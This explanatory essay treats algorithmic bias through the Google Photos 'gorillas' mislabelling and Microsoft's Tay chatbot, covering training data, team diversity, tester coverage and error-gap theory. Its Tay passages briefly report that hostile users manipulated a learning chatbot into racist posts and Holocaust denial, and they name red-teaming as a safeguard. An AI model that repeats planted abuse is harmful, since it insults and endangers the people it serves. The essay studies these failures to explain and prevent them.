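# Biased training data, homogeneous teams and discriminatory AI: the Google Photos and Tay cases

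## The claim, the two cases and the terms needed

Algorithmic bias is a computer system's tendency to give some groups of people worse or less fair results than others. Many of the known cases involve artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from examples, in fields such as hiring, policing and medicine. Two incidents from the mid-2010s, one at Google and one at Microsoft, became the standard illustrations.

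On 28 June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in New York, saw that the Google Photos app had labelled pictures of himself and a friend, both of them Black, as "gorillas". He complained to Google on Twitter, and the company dealt with the problem within 14 hours, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry".

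On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay on Twitter. Tay was a chatbot, a program that converses in text. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called it an experiment in real-time machine learning. Within a day Tay was posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline. The BBC reported in *Tay* that the company apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

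### Three causal claims

People who cite these incidents often explain them by saying that the data left some groups out and that the people who built and tested the systems were too alike to notice. That explanation contains three separate claims about causes.

- The data claim: skewed training data causes failures for particular groups. Training data is the set of examples from which a system learns, such as labelled photos or past conversations. A group suffers under-representation when it has too few examples there, or too uniform ones, for the system to learn it well.
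- The team claim: a homogeneous development team causes such failures. The development team consists of the people who choose the data, design the system and decide when to release it.
- The tester claim: testers who do not resemble the eventual users let failures through. Testers try a system before release to find faults. They need not have caused a fault to be responsible for missing it.

Alciné raised two of these in the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, where he asked what kind of images and people Google had used to prepare the system and brought up the company's search for job candidates of colour. Either problem can occur without the other. A diverse team may train on a skewed dataset because no other large one is available, and a team of white men may pay for a balanced dataset, one with equal numbers of examples from each group. One problem can also cause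 the other. If engineers collect photos mainly of people like themselves, the team's make-up is the remote cause of the failure and the data is the immediate cause, so proving the data claim would not refute the team claim.

### How a photo classifier assigns labels

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns labels, which are category names such as "flower" or "car". Engineers train it on pictures that already have labels instead of writing rules for what a flower looks like. The labels come either from annotators (people who label data or rate a system's outputs) or from the text around a picture on the web. The classifier is a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, and at first its answers are close to random. For each training picture, a procedure measures how far the network's answer is from the correct label and adjusts every number slightly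 to reduce the error. After many passes through the training pictures, the network can label pictures that were not among them.

In *Improving Photo Search*, Chuck Rosenberg of Google (2013) describes the company's photo classifier as it was two years before the incident. The team began with about 2,000 categories and gathered 5,000 training images for each, but launched with only the 1,100 categories on which the network was most precise. The images came from the web, where a picture of a flower is often a careful close-up, while family snapshots contain many other things. Rosenberg found that the network still performed well on personal photos and that its mistakes were mostly ones a person might make, such as taking a donkey for a dog. Although every category had the same number of images, 5,000 pictures of people could include very few dark-skinned faces, and Rosenberg gives no breakdown.

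For a picture *x*, the network computes a score *s*(*x*, *k*) for each label *k*, commonly between 0 and 1. The app displays the label only if *s*(*x*, *k*) ≥ *t*(*k*), where *t*(*k*) is the confidence threshold for that label. Suppose a photo of two people scores 0.81 for "gorilla" and 0.40 for "person", and every threshold is 0.80. The app shows only "gorilla". With a threshold of 0.90 it would show no label, but it would also leave some photos of real gorillas unlabelled.

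The development team sets these thresholds, and the score does not measure how much a wrong label would hurt. A team that foresees the insult can require a much higher score for "gorilla" than for "dog", regardless of the training data. In Google's first response, Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, told Alciné that the company was working both on "words to be careful about in photos of people" and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

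### How a chatbot can reuse what people say to it

Microsoft released few details of Tay's design at first, but press reports linked Tay to XiaoIce, the company's chatbot in China. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) explains how XiaoIce composed its replies two years after Tay's release.

XiaoIce keeps a database of messages people wrote, each paired with the reply it received. The earliest pairs came from social networks, forums and news comments. After the launch in 2014, Microsoft added XiaoIce's own conversations with users, which came to more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. When a new message arrives, the system searches the database for similar messages and retrieves up to 400 of their replies as candidates. A separate neural network, trained on the same pairs, can compose more. The system then ranks the candidates and sends one. By 2018,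 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations.

A chatbot of this kind learns from users, meaning that its behaviour changes after release because of what they say to it. Strangers therefore keep adding to its training data. XiaoIce's developers filtered out stored pairs that contained inappropriate content or replies that did not fit its persona. If such a filter is weak, hostile users can plant replies that the chatbot later repeats to others. This could have produced Tay's messages, but a description of XiaoIce in 2018 cannot establish that it did.

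### An error gap, an insult and a provocation

Google Photos and Tay failed in different ways, and neither incident alone demonstrates an error gap, the kind of failure researchers most often measure. An error gap is the difference between a system's error rates for two groups of people. If a classifier mislabels 5 of every 1,000 photos of one group and 40 of every 1,000 of another, the gap is 3.5 percentage points. Calculating it requires counting successes as well as failures. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 16*, a public record of the Google case, lists it under "unequal performance across groups", a category that an automated classifier chose. The category may well be right, but one mislabelled pair of friends is not enough to calculate an error rate for any group.

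The Google case does show an insulting error. The BBC noted that the same app had been tagging dogs as horses a month earlier, a mistake that required no apology. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) classes the gorilla label as demeaning because, although the word is harmless on most pictures, there is a long history of dehumanising Black people by likening them to gorillas. The harm therefore depends on who is in the picture and what the label means to them. A classifier could mistake people for animals equally often in every group, with an error gap of zero, and still insult some groups far more than others.

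Users provoked Tay's hostile messages. Under-representation explains little here, because a larger share of any group in the original data would not have stopped people from feeding the chatbot abuse after release. Red-teaming, deliberately trying to make a system misbehave before others do, is the more obvious safeguard. The tester claim therefore applies to Tay more directly than the data claim does, at least in its usual form.

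### Where bias enters a system

In "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), published long before either incident, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum argued that a system discriminates unfairly if it denies people a good, or gives them an undesirable result, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds, regardless of what its designers intended. They then classified such bias by its source.

Pre-existing bias is present in society or in individual designers, usually before anyone builds the system. Technical bias arises from the design and its constraints, for instance when a small screen hides some of the options or when designers apply an algorithm in a setting that does not suit it. Emergent bias appears in use, typically some time after the design is complete, because the real users have different abilities, needs or values from those the designers expected. If Google's data inherited a shortage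 of dark-skinned faces from the web, that would be pre-existing bias. Using the same threshold for harmless and insulting labels would be technical bias, and Tay looks like a case of emergent bias.

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022) thinks this division is too coarse for current disputes. Her example is Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected jolts during car journeys so that a city could send repair crews to damaged roads. Richer neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so the app recorded more potholes there. This bias fits all three categories. It is pre-existing because wealth was already unequal, technical because the app needed certain phones, and emergent because the designers misjudged users' access to those phones. Stinson proposes replacing the three sources with two questions: at which stage the bias enters (choice of problem, data collection, algorithm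 design, model building or use), and who, if anyone, is responsible for it. The questions are separate because finding that a dataset is skewed does not show whether the people who gathered it were negligent.

One of Stinson's cases also shows bias without any fault in the data. For the 2020/2021 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then hired teachers too slowly. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. The list of names was complete and correct, and the delay resulted from the alphabetical rule combined with the shortage of teachers.

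### Who holds which claim

The best-known argument over the data claim began on Twitter in June 2020 and concerned PULSE, a tool that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. PULSE searches the faces that a second program, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that would look like the input when blurred. It does not recover the lost detail. A user gave it a pixelated but recognisable photo of Barack Obama, and it returned the face of a white man.

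Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied: "ML systems are biased when data is biased" (ML is machine learning). He said the collection of Flickr portraits used to train StyleGAN contained mainly white people, and that if the same system were trained on pictures from Senegal, everyone would look African. VentureBeat reported an analysis of part of the collection that found far more white men and women than Black women.

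Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, answered, "You can’t just reduce harms to dataset bias." In the exchange that The Gradient reproduces, her own tweets refer LeCun to a tutorial she had co-presented and ask him to listen to researchers from marginalised communities. They do not argue that people and institutions choose the data, although later accounts sometimes credit her side with that argument. Other participants discussed the people behind the system. Ricardo Prada suggested that the bias might lie largely in the researchers, who had made dozens of decisions between the idea and publication. Charles Isbell objected that LeCun's framing relieved designers of the duty to examine their own assumptions. El Mahdi El Mhamdi blamed the mathematics. He argued that a system trained on the entire American population to minimise the average error will still make almost everyone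 look white, whereas one that minimises the median error might not.

LeCun then narrowed his position. He listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features (the properties of the input that a system uses), the architecture of the model, the objective it optimises and the way people deploy it. He had not said that systems are biased *only* when data is biased, but he maintained that data had become the primary cause, because modern networks learn their own features instead of using ones that engineers design by hand. Gebru had never denied that data matters. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (2021) points out that a 2019 paper she co-wrote warns of models that reproduce or amplify biases in their datasets. The remaining dispute was over how much the data explains and whether naming it as a cause excuses the designers.

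Sachit Menon and colleagues, who developed PULSE, considered in the bias section of *PULSE* (2020) whether their search was confined to a region of StyleGAN's possible faces where people of colour were scarce. Varying the size of the region seemed to make no difference, and they came to suspect StyleGAN itself. This only partly supports LeCun, because StyleGAN's design could be responsible as well as its training set. To separate the two, someone would have to retrain StyleGAN on other faces, which is the Senegal experiment that LeCun described as if its result were obvious.

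The claim about teams has a separate history. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, made an early version of it in a 2016 essay on AI's "white guy problem". In *Discriminating Systems*, West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) declared a "diversity crisis" in the field and backed it with figures on how few women and Black people the large companies employed. These figures show that the teams were homogeneous, but not whether that changed what the systems did. Stinson assumes that it did, and attributes the narrowness of common image datasets partly to the lack of diversity in computer science departments, but does not measure the effect.

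### What evidence could decide between the claims

A case report can prove that a failure happened, but seldom why, unless the company opens its data and testing records. An audit is a test of a finished system, often by outsiders, that compares its results across groups. It measures the error gap through disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting accuracy separately for each group instead of as one average. But skewed data, a poor choice of objective and a badly set threshold can all produce the same gap, and an audit of the finished product cannot distinguish between these causes.

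To test the data claim, a researcher has to train the same system more than once and change only the training examples. To test the team claim, different people have to build a system for the same task from the same data. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, came close to doing both at once. They asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to write programs that predict people's scores on a mathematics test, and randomly gave each engineer either a representative sample of training data or a skewed one. Some of those with the skewed sample also received a reminder about bias, with or without technical advice on correcting it. The skewed data caused most of the biased predictions. The experiment tests the data claim better than the team claim, because researchers cannot assign an engineer's race or gender at random. They could only compare the engineers who took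 part, few of whom were Black or Latino, and each engineer worked alone, so the experiment did not compare teams.

The claim about testers needs another study design. The researcher gives different groups of testers the same faulty system and the same instructions, then records which faults each group finds. The instructions must be the same because testers told to look for racial insults may find them whatever their background.

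## Why skewed data and narrow testing lead to errors for some groups: the theory

A classifier can work badly for a small group even when nobody meant to neglect that group. The standard training method, empirical risk minimisation, looks for the rule with the lowest average error over the training data, and errors on a small group have little effect on that average.

### Why a low average can hide a high error

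Suppose that group A supplies 95% of the training photos and group B 5%, and that the network could settle on either of two rules, with these invented error rates:

| | Error on A | Error on B | Average with 95% A, 5% B | Average with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 2% | 30% | 3.4% | 16% |
| Rule 2 | 4% | 6% | 4.1% | 5% |

The average weights each group's error by its share of the data, so rule 1's average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. Rule 2 would cut B's error by 24 points, which lowers the average by 1.2 points, but it would add two points to A's error, which raises the average by 1.9. Training therefore selects rule 1. If the groups had equal shares, the change in B's error would lower the average by 12 points and the change in A's would raise it by 1, so training would select rule 2. Rule 2 has the lower average error once B supplies more than one photo in 13,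 or 7.7%, which is far below an equal share.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for a low average error combined with a high error in a small group. One of its examples is speech recognition that works well overall and badly for minority accents. At every step of a neural network's training, each group shifts the network's adjustable numbers towards values that would reduce its own errors, and *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) shows that a group with a small share of the data has only a weak effect. In that paper's data on automated marking, high-scoring pupils who were still learning English wrote less than 1% of all the answers.

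The example works only because no available rule is best for both groups. If the network could learn a rule with 2% errors on A and 6% on B, training would choose it whatever the groups' shares of the data. A developer who told the system to minimise the error of the worst-served group, rather than the average error, would get rule 2 from the same 95:5 data, because its highest group error is 6%, compared with 30% for rule 1. Skewed data and the decision to minimise the average therefore cause the failure together, and changing either would prevent it.

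How a system measures error can also change how much a minority counts. Hashimoto and colleagues consider a system that must make a single guess for everyone when the right answer is −1 for one group and +1 for the other. If the first group makes up 95% of the data, minimising the squared error gives a guess of −0.9, slightly closer to the minority's answer than −1. Minimising the absolute error gives the median, −1, so the minority has no effect on the guess. In the PULSE argument, El Mhamdi suggested that a median might treat minorities better than an average. In this example it treats them worse, although a system that receives a picture of each person does not have to give everyone the same answer.

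Each group's share of the data can also change over time. In another of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, two groups start with 1,000 users each and receive equally accurate results. Users leave in proportion to the errors they experience, and the developers retrain the system on data from its current users. By chance, one group becomes slightly smaller, so the next version is more accurate for the other group and more of the smaller group leaves. After 500 rounds, hardly any data comes from the smaller group, even though the dataset was balanced at the start.

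### Too few examples to learn from

A small group can also suffer because the system has too few examples to estimate the group's pattern. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simple case in which two groups share the same relationship between inputs and outcome, but one starts from a higher level. As an invented example, pupils' exam marks might rise equally with each hour of study at two schools, although one school's pupils begin ten marks ahead. The system can learn the effect of studying from all the pupils, but it can learn a school's starting level only from that school's pupils.

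The expected squared error for group *g* is then roughly *v* × (1 + 1/*n*(*g*)), where *v* is the unpredictable variation in marks and *n*(*g*) is the number of examples from the group. Another small term shrinks as the whole dataset grows. With 100 pupils split 95:5, the term 1/*n*(*g*) adds about 1% to the larger group's error and 20% to the smaller group's. With 100,000 pupils in the same proportions, it adds only 0.02% to the smaller group's error.

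A shortage of examples therefore fades as the dataset grows, even if the groups' shares stay the same, but the averaging problem remains. A million photos split 95:5 would still give averages of 3.4% and 4.1%, and training would still pick rule 1. If a group's excess error persists as the dataset grows in constant proportions, a developer can conclude that a shortage of examples is not the main cause.

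### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, put these causes into one equation. Imagine that a team trains the same kind of system many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. For each group, the expected error has three components:

- Noise is the error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the available inputs. If two people have identical records and only one of them earns over $50,000, no rule can be right about both.
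- Bias, here a statistical term and not a synonym for unfairness, is the error that arises because the system's typical prediction differs from the best possible one. A model too simple to fit both groups has this problem.
- Variance is the error that arises because individual training runs scatter around the typical prediction. It is large when each sample contains few examples of a group.

The equation for one group is error(*g*) = noise(*g*) + bias(*g*) + variance(*g*). For groups A and B, the error gap is the absolute value of

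(noise(A) − noise(B)) + (bias(A) − bias(B)) + (variance(A) − variance(B)).

For yes-or-no predictions, the components of the error are weighted. Scatter between runs can reduce the error where the typical prediction is wrong, because some runs then happen to be right.

Rule 1's high error on B is mainly bias, since training would produce rule 1 however large the sample was. Error caused by too few examples is variance. Terms in the equation can also cancel, so one problem can hide another. If A has 3 points more noise and B has 3 points more variance, an audit finds no gap. More photos of B would then reduce B's error and open a gap without harming anyone.

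A more flexible model can reduce bias and more examples can reduce variance, but only new kinds of information can reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between the groups, a developer without extra information can give them equal expected errors only by adding bias or variance to the best possible predictions, which makes the predictions worse for at least one group.

Chen and colleagues then applied the analysis to real data, first using 32,561 census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. The system missed different shares of high-earning men and women, and this gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. They estimated by extrapolation that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points, and one of about 8 points in the share of lower earners wrongly predicted to be high earners. Among managers and executives,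 the system missed 41% of the women with high incomes and 16% of the men. Chen and colleagues suspect that the recorded variables explain men's pay in these jobs better than women's. If so, the remedy is to describe the jobs in more detail.

The second task was to predict deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 71% of the sample, but Hispanic patients, at 3.4%, had the lowest error. Black and Hispanic patients died at almost the same rate, yet the system's error rates for the two groups were very different. A group's share of the data therefore cannot predict its error by itself. For a third task, predicting book ratings from reviews, Chen and colleagues estimated that adding reviews of books by writers of the less represented gender might remove the gap completely.

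### A formula for a group's error

Chen and colleagues modelled each group's error as a function of the number of its own examples. Rolf and colleagues added the effect of everyone else's:

error(*g*) ≈ *σ*(*g*)² / *n*(*g*)^*p* + *τ*(*g*)² / *n*^*q* + *δ*(*g*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *n*(*g*) is the number of training examples from group *g*, and *n* is the number from all groups together.
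- *σ*(*g*) measures how much of the group's error only its own examples can reduce.
- *τ*(*g*) measures how much of the error examples from any group can reduce.
- *p* and *q* are positive exponents that determine how quickly these two parts shrink.
- *δ*(*g*) is the error that remains however much data the developers collect.

Rolf and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the formula describes typical behaviour, and they apply it only above a minimum number of examples per group. If *σ*(*g*) is zero, group membership is irrelevant to the task and the group benefits equally from anyone's data. If *τ*(*g*) is zero, data from other groups does not help it.

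Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, letting the exponents differ between groups, and found cases near both extremes. In a task with photos of animals and vehicles, each group's error depended almost entirely on its own examples. For book-rating predictions, the total number of reviews mattered more. In a task with skin-lesion images, images of younger patients did little to reduce errors for patients aged 55 and over, but the younger group did benefit from a larger total number of images.

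The exponents determine how much more data an improvement takes. The fitted *p* for animals was 0.47, so halving the part of the error that depends on the group's own examples would take about 4.4 times as many animal photos. For the older patients in the skin data, *p* was 0.20, and halving that part would take 32 times as many images.

These fitted values are rough, because quite different values can match the same results. Rolf and colleagues tested whether developers could use a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to decide which mix to collect next. On average, the recommended mixes lowered the error for the worse-served group. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%. More generally, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that developers routinely predict a model's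 overall training error in advance, but that predicting some other properties, including biases, remains difficult.

### Causes that counting examples does not capture

The formula treats every example from a group as an independent draw from that group. A thousand photos of 20 people are not independent draws, because the fiftieth picture of the same face adds little. A thousand studio portraits also contain little information about faces at night or in profile. Either collection could look balanced in a table of counts and still omit most of the group's variety. The marking data has a similar problem within the group of English learners. High scorers wrote only 3.76% of the group's answers, so even a large number of answers would include few examples of English learners writing well.

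Wrong labels cause a different kind of error. If annotators mislabel one group more often than another, the system learns their mistakes as if they were correct. The damage depends on whether the system can tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment on medical images in which researchers relabelled 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy. When the network couldn't easily distinguish the groups, correct labels from the other group mostly made up for the wrong ones. Accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further when the network could distinguish them, because it could then learn a separate, wrong rule for that group.

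Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, reach the same conclusion for tables of personal data, where inputs such as marital status can reveal a person's sex. They also warn that adding badly labelled examples of a disadvantaged group may harm the group more than leaving it out.

A label can also be loaded, meaning that it insults or judges people. If annotators attach such labels to pictures of one group, a system that repeats them scores as accurate, because the standard measure of error only compares its output with the labels. Even if every training label is correct and harmless for its own photo, the average counts an insulting mistake the same as any other, and using equal numbers of photos of each group does not change that. Developers can raise the confidence threshold and also penalize such mistakes more heavily in training.

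Poor exposure of dark skin is a fault in the picture itself. A camera that sets its exposure for a bright background can reduce a dark face to a patch of almost uniform pixels. If the outlines of the eyes and nose are missing from the file, no classifier can recover them. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is noise. Better exposure would remove it, whereas thousands more photos with the same fault would not. But if a person can still recognise the face and the classifier fails only because it was trained on few such pictures, more examples should help.

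*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) derives another, less obvious effect for numerical predictions. When inputs are noisy, a system relies on them less, and its predictions move towards the average of the whole population. Errors are then larger for a group whose own average is far from the population's. The majority is less affected because it largely determines the population average.

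### What the theory predicts about balancing

Developers can balance a dataset in several ways, and the theory predicts a different result for each. Suppose the dataset contains 95,000 photos of group A and 5,000 of group B.

Collecting 90,000 new photos of B helps with both averaging and shortage, because it gives B equal weight in the average and reduces both shrinking terms in Rolf and colleagues' formula.

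Counting each existing photo of B 19 times also makes the weights equal, which moves training from rule 1 to rule 2. But it adds no information about B, and any mislabelled photo of B is counted 19 times as well. Rolf and colleagues note that such weighting makes the estimated error unstable when a group is severely under-represented.

Deleting 90,000 photos of A has the least certain effect. In the formula, B still has 5,000 photos while the total falls from 100,000 to 10,000, so B's error rises or stays the same. The gap may still narrow, but only because A's error rises more. In the example of the two rules, the same deletion cuts B's error from 30% to 6%. The predictions differ because extra data never hurts a group in the formula, while the groups compete in the example. Rolf and colleagues found a real case of competition in their skin-lesion images. One study had supplied 7,401 of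 the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed benign lesions. Leaving that study out made the system better at separating malignant from benign lesions in images from the other studies.

Equal numbers are not always the best target either. Rolf and colleagues derive the shares of training data that minimise total error across the population, assuming the same exponent *p* for every group. Each group's share should be proportional to (*γ*(*g*) × *σ*(*g*)²)^(1/(*p*+1)), where *γ*(*g*) is its share of the population. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, with *p* = 1 and equal *σ*, the best share is about 19%. If *σ*² is four times as large for the small group, the best share rises to 31%. Even a developer who cares only about total accuracy should therefore over-represent a small group whose *σ* is at least as large as the majority's.

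Equalizing the groups' errors requires a different mix. In the formula, equal numbers of examples from each group achieve this if *σ*, *τ* and *δ* are the same for both. If *δ* is higher for one group, the gap may remain at any feasible size. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) makes a related point about systems that use one shared rule. Even with equal numbers of examples, the same mistake in estimating that rule can raise one group's error more than the other's, because the groups' inputs have different distributions.

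Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, prove that balancing the groups in the training data can achieve little when a network already represents them in nearly the same way. A network's internal representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes before giving its answer. The theorem applies when this representation is fixed and developers train only the final step. Among examples with the same correct label, the difference between the two groups' representations is measured by total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If this distance is at most *ε*, changing the groups' shares in the data can change either group's accuracy by at most 2*ε* plus the change in overall accuracy. With *ε* = 0.01 and an overall change of one percentage point, the limit is three percentage points.

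The same condition keeps the two groups' accuracies within *ε* of each other for every correct label. The theorem therefore rules out a large benefit mainly where the accuracy gap was already small. It is no reason to worry less about a network that represents dark-skinned faces poorly because it was trained on few of them. In experiments, Alloula and colleagues found that accuracy depended more on the groups' shares where the representations were further apart.

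### The chance that testers miss a fault

The arithmetic behind the claim about testers is simpler. Let *q* now be the share of a group's members who would see a certain fault if they tried the system, and *n* the number of members who test it. Each tester misses the fault with probability 1 − *q*, so if the tests are independent, the probability that everyone misses it is (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Share of the group for whom the fault shows | 2 testers from the group | 13 testers | 60 testers |
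|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 88% | 55% |
| 5% | 90% | 51% | 5% |
| 20% | 64% | 5% | under 0.1% |

If everyone tests the system on photos of themselves, only testers from the affected group count towards *n*. A company with 100 testers, 2 of them from the group, has a 90% chance of missing a fault that shows for 5% of the group's members. Adding a thousand testers from other groups would not change that figure. Raising the group's share of testers reduces the total number needed. To include 60 members of the group, the company would need 3,000 testers at a 2% share but only about 460 at 13%.

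The calculation comes from research on software usability. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) estimated the number of problems found by *i* people as *N* × (1 − (1 − *λ*)^*i*), where *N* is the total number of problems and *λ* is the chance that one person reveals an average problem. They fitted the formula to data from 11 studies, some with ordinary users and some with evaluators who inspected the design. The average *λ* was 0.31, so five people would find about 84% of the problems. *λ* varied between studies from 0.12 to 0.58, and Nielsen and Landauer list the representativeness of the test users among the factors that affect it.

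An average *λ* can be misleading when only one group encounters a fault, because testers outside that group may have no chance of finding it. Nielsen (2000) later recommended testing three or four users from each group when a product has two distinct groups of users, and three from each when it has more. Three testers have a 67% chance of finding a problem that affects 31% of their group, but only a 14% chance if it affects 5%. The advice therefore works much better for common problems, such as a confusing menu, than for rare ones, such as an occasional wrong label.

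Results from small samples depend heavily on luck. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) reports a test with 60 users, and compares random sets drawn from them. Some sets of five users found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. With 20 users, every set found at least 95%.

For a photo app, *q* also depends on how many pictures each person tries. If a wrong label appears on one in 1,000 photos of the group and each tester uploads 50, about 5% of testers will see it. With 500 photos each, about 39% will, and the chance that two testers both miss it falls from 90% to 37%. This assumes that the photos are varied, because 500 pictures from the same office under the same lights are not 500 independent trials. The photos don't have to show the testers. A team with no Black members could run the app on a varied collection of photos of Black people and, under the formula, would have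 the same chance of seeing the wrong label.

Somebody must then notice the label and report it. Nielsen and Landauer similarly distinguish between a user running into a problem and the experimenter noticing it. If only half of those who see a fault report it, *q* falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance that none of 60 testers reports it rises from 5% to 22%. The tester's background could matter here even when the photos are the same, for instance if members of the insulted group recognise the insult more quickly, though the formula cannot show whether they do.

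After release, many more people use the system than tested it. If a million members of the group use the app, a fault that appears for 5% of them affects 50,000 people. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives this difference in scale as one reason tests of language models miss failures. The other is that real users may ask for different things than testers do, and their requests may be more likely to provoke a failure. For a chatbot such as Tay, only testers who behave like hostile users therefore count towards *n*, because sixty polite testers of every background could all miss a fault that appears only when users are abusive.

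## Case report: Google Photos labels two Black people as gorillas

Google launched its stand-alone Photos app in May 2015. The app stored people's pictures and sorted them into albums by content, such as dogs or birthday parties. Its best-known mistake, labelling two Black people as gorillas, became public a month later, on Sunday 28 June.

### The album and the first fixes

Jacky Alciné was half-watching an awards show that evening when he noticed the automatic albums, according to WNYC. Most were labelled correctly. CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* lists "airplanes", "skyscrapers", "bikes" and "cars" among the labels in his screenshot, along with a set of graduation pictures. The album labelled "Gorillas" contained photos of Alciné and a friend, a Black woman. Metz (2021) writes in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* that it held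 more than 80 pictures, all from one concert in a Brooklyn park nearly a year earlier.

Alciné posted the screenshot on Twitter. In tweets reproduced in Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces*, he asked what kind of "sample image data" Google had collected to get such a result. He added that the app made this error only with his photos of the two of them together. He wrote that he understood how such an error could happen but was more concerned with why.

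Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social products, replied within two hours and asked permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. The first fix stopped the app from making "gorilla" albums, but searches for the word could still turn up photos. Zunger said the software had failed to recognise a face in these photos. Because this fix did not fully work, Google decided to stop giving the label to any photo, according to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015). Zunger confirmed the removal on Tuesday 30 June, as Ars Technica's *Google dev apologizes after Photos app tags black people as gorillas* (2015) reports.

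In its apology, Google promised "immediate action" and acknowledged that automatic labelling still needed a lot of work, but did not name a cause. Ten years later, in *Commercially Encoded Perspectives, Communally Decoded Intent*, Alciné (2025) recalled that he had to hide his friend's identity for two years and had moved from New York to California.

### Photo categories and face recognition

The "gorillas" album came from the app's category labelling, which assigns words such as "car" or "graduation" to a picture. Business Insider guessed that the error lay in facial recognition, but that is a separate function. It works out whose face is in a picture, so that the app can gather all the pictures of someone's niece, to use CBS News's example. Face detection, a third function, establishes only whether a picture contains a face. The app could have told Alciné's friend apart from everyone else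 in his collection and still labelled her photos "gorillas".

Zunger's remark about undetected faces implies that the first fix withheld the "gorilla" label from pictures in which the software found a face. Such a fix works well only if the software rarely mislabels a person and misses the face in the same picture. Suppose, with invented figures, that the app labels one in 1,000 photos of a group's members "gorilla" and that the face detector misses 5% of faces. If the errors are independent, the fix reduces the rate of mislabelling to one in 20,000. But a dark or blurred picture can cause both errors. If the detector misses half the faces in the mislabelled pictures, the rate falls only to one in 2,000.

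### The system as Google described it in 2013

Rosenberg's 2013 post describes Google's photo search two years before the incident, so some details may have changed by 2015. Google had acquired the rights to technology from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, whose neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in October 2012, and launched a product based on that research in little more than six months. In Google's own tests, the new networks had twice the average precision of the other methods its engineers tried.

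The engineers started with the most popular labels on Google+ Photos, kept those that a person could recognise by sight, and then dropped the least precise. None of these criteria measures how much harm a wrong label would do. In all the post's examples of mistakes, the system confuses one animal with another, and none involves a person.

A label can be accurate in a test but wrong most of the time in people's albums, because its precision, the share of photos given the label that actually show the subject, depends on how common the subject is. Suppose a system recognises 90% of gorilla photos and wrongly applies the label to one in 10,000 other photos. In a test set where half the photos show gorillas, more than 99.9% of its "gorilla" labels are right. If only one in 50,000 family photos shows a gorilla, about 15% are right. Rosenberg does not give the mix of subjects in Google's test set.

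The post also explains that the network turns each picture into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. For each label, the final layer then draws one flat boundary between the points that receive the label and those that do not. In a system of this kind, training pictures of people help to push the "gorilla" boundary away from the points for people. If hardly any of those pictures show dark-skinned people, the boundary may be poorly placed near the points for their photos, and some of those photos may fall on the wrong side. Biased training data could have caused Google's error in this way, but the 2013 post cannot show that it did.

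### Explanations from inside Google

The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015) quotes tweets in which Zunger, explaining the error, mentioned obscured faces and "different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting". He added that the system used to tag people of all races as dogs "for similar reasons". He made these general remarks about image recognition within days of the complaint and did not present them as the result of examining Alciné's photos.

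His explanation would fit concert pictures taken in poor light, although the news reports do not describe the light. It could also explain why the app correctly labeled the graduation photos, but a cap and gown may be enough to identify a graduation, whoever is wearing them. The data claim could still be true even if the contrast was poor, because more training photos can help when the details of a face are visible in the file.

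Alciné's 2025 essay traces the contrast problem further back, to a photographic industry that developed its products around white skin. It quotes Earl Kage, a former research manager at Kodak, who said the company did not treat black skin as a serious problem at the time. In that case, the physical and social explanations overlap, because people chose which skin tones the film should reproduce well.

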